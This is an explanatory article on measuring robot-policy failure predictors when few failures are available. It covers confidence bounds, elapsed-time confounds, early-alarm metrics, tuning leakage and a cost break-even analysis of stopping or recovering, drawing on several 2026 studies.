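If a predictor misses one failure, it takes 46 failures to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures. At a 5% failure rate, that means about 920 rollouts. False alarms are much easier to measure because most rollouts succeed. A test of 580 rollouts would include about 551 successes, enough to measure a 10% false-alarm rate to within 2.5 percentage points.

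The formula counts rollouts rather than camera frames, so a slip that fills 200 frames is one failure. Mahato and Ren point out that neighbouring steps belong to the same rollout, so engineers should resample whole rollouts when they compute confidence intervals. If all three of the packing arm's failures involved the same bent clip, they are closer to one independent failure than to three.

The stove and cup experiments in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* show how wide these margins are in practice. There were so few rollouts that the researchers tested the predictor, MIND, on each one after training it on all the others, so every failure could be used for both training and testing. On the stove task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm on 1 of 8 successes. By the same calculation, the true catch rate could be as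 low as 44%, and the true false-alarm rate as high as 47%.

A test with few failures is also a poor way to choose between two predictors. Only failures that one predictor catches and the other misses help to show which is better. If the predictors are equally good, each such failure is equally likely to favour either one, so three of them will all favour the same predictor a quarter of the time. At least six are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

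### When elapsed time passes for prediction

Suppose the packing arm nearly always finishes within 130 seconds, and failed rollouts run until the 180-second time limit. An alarm that sounds at second 131 would catch every failure with hardly any false alarms, without using any images.

Many benchmarks stop a rollout once it succeeds, so elapsed time alone can reveal failure. Jadhav and colleagues tested a predictor that used only elapsed time on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, and it flagged every failure at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they cut off each rollout at the length of the task's shortest success, the predictor's AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

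A score can have a higher AUROC just because failed rollouts are longer, even if it doesn't use elapsed time. Suppose a score is pure noise and the predictor uses its highest value in each rollout. If successes last 13 decisions and failures last 28, a success and a failure together have 41 values. The highest is in the failure with probability 28/41, so the AUROC is 0.68.

Those lengths are the medians in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of how VLAs respond to reworded instructions. It tested four success-only scores on 500 rollouts, first over whole rollouts and then over the first five decisions, which every rollout reached:

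| Score | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement when the instruction is reworded | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement when the image is shifted or recoloured | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement when noise is added to the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive action chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

All four confidence intervals in the second column include 0.5. But only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so according to the paper, the test was too small to show whether the scores contain a weak signal.

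Cutting the rollouts could also remove the failure itself. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) checked for this in a set of recorded demonstrations. In the faulty ones, the robot dropped a bowl and kept moving until the time limit. The paper cut the demonstrations at step 324, the length of the shortest success, and by then the robot had already dropped the bowl in 91% of the faulty ones. Although most of the failures remained, the AUROC of a score that compares trajectories fell from 1.000 to 0.638, so most of its apparent accuracy had come from length.

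In other tasks, the cut does remove failures. In a test where two simulated arms lifted a pot, MIND's AUROC was 0.58, but the researchers scored only the opening frames, and 58 of the 91 failures came later. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well MIND detects a dropped pot.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a method from survival analysis that can test later alarms too. At each decision, it compares only the rollouts still running, which have all lasted equally long. In a harder version of the test with 51 failures, disagreement over reworded instructions had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first decision to the seventh, while the other scores were no better than guessing. By the twelfth decision, activation noise and chunk inconsistency scored higher, at 0.70 to 0.79. The later comparisons are also biased, because the quick successes have finished and the failures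 are compared only with slow ones.

Another simple check is to compare the predictor with one that uses only elapsed time. MIND's developers used a timer that raises an alarm when a rollout has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. In simulation, the timer's median alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND, so MIND was relying on more than elapsed time.

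### Giving more credit to earlier alarms

Balanced accuracy gives a late catch the same credit as an early one. Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) as a remedy. A caught failure earns 1 − t/T instead of 1, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the time limit:

TWA = ½ × [average credit over all failed rollouts + (1 − false-alarm rate)].

A missed failure scores 0. A predictor that is always right but waits until the last moment scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, and one that flags every rollout at the first step scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. A predictor that never raises an alarm also scores 0.5.

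Scoring by TWA instead of balanced accuracy changes some rankings. On the rope task, FIPER had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than action-chunk entropy alone. But entropy raised its alarms after 13% of the allowed time and FIPER after 33%, so entropy had the higher TWA, 0.75 against 0.68.

TWA has drawbacks too. It reduces the credit for detected failures but counts false alarms in full, so it can favour a predictor that rarely raises an alarm. On PushT, STAC and FIPER had the same balanced accuracy and STAC's alarms came later, yet STAC had the higher TWA (0.58 against 0.55). STAC missed about half the failures. The published averages imply that FIPER caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on more than half of the successful runs.

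The credit also depends on how long after the start of the rollout the alarm comes, not how long after the failure began. If the packing arm's gripper closes off-centre at second 40, an alarm at second 10, when nothing has gone wrong yet, gets more credit than one at second 45. On two simulated suites, 29 to 38% of alarms from a predictor that read all of OpenVLA's activations in one layer came before the failure began. Measuring the delay from the start of the failure, as in MIND's evaluation, avoids this problem. With only three recordings, marking those starts by hand takes little work.

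Seligmann and colleagues propose another measure, AUCPDT, which combines precision, catch rate and detection time over all thresholds. Lower values are better. On a task with cups, STAC had the highest area under the precision-recall curve of six methods, at 0.98, but the worst AUCPDT, at 0.42. A check that compares one action chunk with the next needs much less computation, and it had an area under the curve of 0.97 and an AUCPDT of 0.28.

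### How tuning uses up failures

A method trained only on successes can still depend on failures if they are used to choose its settings. For each method in the FIPER comparison, Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 decisions and three kinds of threshold. They kept the setting with the highest TWA over all the test environments, which included the failures used for the final results. Because they did this for every method, the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores are probably higher than an engineer would get on a new task.

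Xu and colleagues fitted their scores on successes too. When a score could take several combinations of observations and actions as input, they chose the combination by "empirical performance", which a project with no failures can't do.

With few failures, even a useless predictor can look perfect after enough tuning. An alarm that sounds at random on a fifth of rollouts has a 0.8% chance of catching all three of the packing arm's failures. If the owner tries 150 such alarms, one for each combination of 50 windows and three thresholds, there is a 70% chance that at least one catches all three. Neighbouring settings behave alike, so the real chance is lower than 70%. Even so, the 37% bound no longer holds if the owner chose the settings by looking at those failures.

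MIND's results show how unreliable such choices can be. A version that takes the highest of three scores did best on two simulated suites, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.97. On the real robot, its AUROC was 0.68 on the stove task and 0.43 on the cups task. A different version came first on each of those tasks, so the simulation results could not have identified the best version for both.

Jadhav and colleagues took more care. They designed their predictor on one simulated suite, chose the remaining settings on separate development data, and locked those settings before opening the five test suites, each of which they opened only once. They also published the order of events and disclosed one exception, a real-robot plan that they committed about two hours after seeing its result.

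A robot owner with three recorded failures can use published default settings, or tune the predictor on simulated failures and keep the real ones for testing. Successful rollouts are still enough to set the alarm threshold.

### Provoked failures and unfamiliar kinds

Failures that researchers provoke by changing the scene may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Xu and colleagues noticed that scores computed without training, such as STAC and a measure of movement smoothness, did better in changed scenes than in normal ones. They suggest that failed rollouts in changed scenes may differ more clearly from normal successes, for instance because the arm jitters. The surgical predictor described earlier also missed a larger share of natural failures than of induced ones.

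Creating test failures by changing labels is riskier still. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) warns that a detector trained on such data learns the rule used to create the failures. The study instead takes simulated episodes that the robot had marked as successful and separates the real successes from the false ones. Joint readings revealed almost every false success when the robot had failed to transfer an object, but only some when it had failed to insert one. Detecting failed insertions reliably required camera images. An engineer who tested only on failed transfers would wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't need a camera to detect failures. Because a robot can mark a failure as a success, a person should also check the test labels.

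Natural failures can be specific to the job. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a policy that moves bags from a bin into boxes. In 65% of failed episodes, the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23% the robot grasped several bags, and in 15% the bag was not fully inside the box. Moving the camera or dimming the lights might not cause any of these failures.

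To find out how a predictor handles a kind of failure it has never seen, an engineer can hold out each kind in turn. For the bag-packing robot, this would mean:

- removing every rollout with a multiple-bag grasp from the training data, even if it also contains another error
- removing simulated or generated versions of the same error
- choosing all settings without those rollouts
- measuring the catch rate on multiple-bag grasps alone, then repeating the process for the other kinds.

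A score fitted only on successes needs no retraining for each round, but its settings may still have come from the held-out kind.

Listing results by kind of failure helps even when nothing is held out. On the cup task, MIND's best version caught 8 of 14 failures, but this overall rate of 57% doesn't represent its performance on either cup. It caught all six failures on the second cup. It missed all four on the first because those attempts ended before reaching any state the predictor had learned. Even with only four examples, those misses put the true catch rate for first-cup failures below 53%, with 95% confidence.

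### Whether acting on the alarm helps

A correct alarm is of little use if the robot can no longer recover, or if stopping it does more harm than letting it fail. *RESCUE*, published in October 2026, tests for both problems by replaying the same moment with different responses. While a simulated robot works, the software saves the full state of the robot and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. It later restores each saved state and runs the rest of the rollout several times with small random disturbances to the arm. In some runs the policy continues. In others the robot first follows a fixed recovery routine of pausing, lowering and releasing anything the gripper was commanded to hold, and backing away.

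The researchers did this for 1,562 rollouts of two VLAs, of which 262 failed, and ran 128,340 continuations. They call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%. For one of the policies, OpenVLA-OFT, on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark:

| Response available | Failures with a recoverable state | Median last recoverable step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | 44 of 220 |
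| Recovery routine | 33 of 66 | 64 of 220 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | 64 of 220 |

For about half of these failures, no alarm could have led to a likely success within the same attempt. When the policy simply continued, the last recoverable state usually came before any visible accident, a median of 34 steps before the robot dropped the object. On a deliberately weakened policy, however, the routine reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 51 of 87 to 41.

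*RESCUE* then asks whether it pays to stop the robot and start again. With the catch rate c and the base rate b, stopping breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

f* = b/(1 − b) × cS/W,

where S is the average cost saved by stopping a failing rollout early and W is the average extra cost of stopping a good one. The researchers assume that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful rollout. One simple predictor counts the decisions since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. It caught 88% of failures, and each catch saved 0.09 resets, while each false alarm cost 1.24. With 13.7% of rollouts failing, the break-even rate is 1.0%. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without the predictor. Even a perfect predictor that recognised every failure at the first step could afford false alarms on only about 3% of successes.

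Standard measures mostly failed to reveal this. The researchers compared real predictors with suitable baselines on matched test sets, using AUCPDT, three versions of AUROC and a measure of whether alarms came in time. The predictors passed 61 of these 75 checks, but acting on their alarms did not clearly beat never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons. One predictor modelled on *SAFE* ranked failures well, but the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new tasks. Stopping every rollout at step 168 cost far less than using the predictor that counts steps without progress, and about the same as never intervening.

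The response to an alarm matters as much as the predictor. Responding to the same alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Alarms were also worth more when failures were common. On weakened policies, the *SAFE*-style predictor saved money in three of six tests, and it saved the most in the test where 34% of rollouts failed.

Despite these results, failure predictors may still be useful in other settings. Every failure in *RESCUE* was a simulated rollout that ran out of time, so none broke anything. The researchers also assumed the penalty for a reset, although the step-counting predictor still produced a net loss when they reduced that penalty to the equivalent of two successful rollouts.

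The owner of the packing arm can use the same formula with different times. Suppose a reset takes half a minute, every alarm comes halfway through a two-minute rollout, and the catch rate is 67%. Stopping a failure saves one minute. A false alarm adds about 1.6 minutes, which is the time for the reset and a fresh job minus the minute that the interrupted rollout still needed. The break-even false-alarm rate is 2.2%, well below the 11% in the earlier example. If each failure also broke a glass that took 30 minutes to clear up, and the alarm prevented the breakage, the break-even rate would be 34%.

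A test on a working robot had more favourable results. Ajith and colleagues connected RoboMonitor to a real reel-packing robot with predefined recovery routines. In 40 trials, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, 13 recoveries succeeded, and the robot completed 35 trials without any false recoveries. Intervention was more likely to help here because failures were common and each alarm triggered a specific repair. Because the test included only 18 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 62%.

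### A procedure for fewer than ten failures

Even nine catches out of nine support a catch rate of only 72%. A project with so few failures can still run a useful test:

1. Before running the predictor on any real failure, write down what counts as a failure, what the alarm will trigger and every setting. Use published defaults or simulated failures to choose the settings.
2. Keep all the real failures for the test. Label the kind of each one and the moment it began.
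3. Set the threshold on one group of successes and count false alarms on another, preferably from a different day. The packing arm's owner has already used all 57 successes for fitting and calibration, so this takes another two hours of recording.
4. Run the predictor once on the failures, with a clock alongside it. Compare scores only over times that every rollout reached, or among rollouts still running.
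5. Give the result as counts, with the lower bound, the kind of each missed failure and the delay of each alarm. "Three of three, at least 37%" is more honest than "100%".
6. Put the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the costs into the break-even formula. Repeat the calculation with the lower bound on the catch rate.
7. If a missed alarm can't injure anyone, let the predictor run silently during normal work, recording alarms without acting on them. The packing arm adds a failure about every 40 minutes, so it would reach 29 in two or three shifts. If the owner changes the predictor after studying a failure, that failure becomes training data and the count starts again with new ones.
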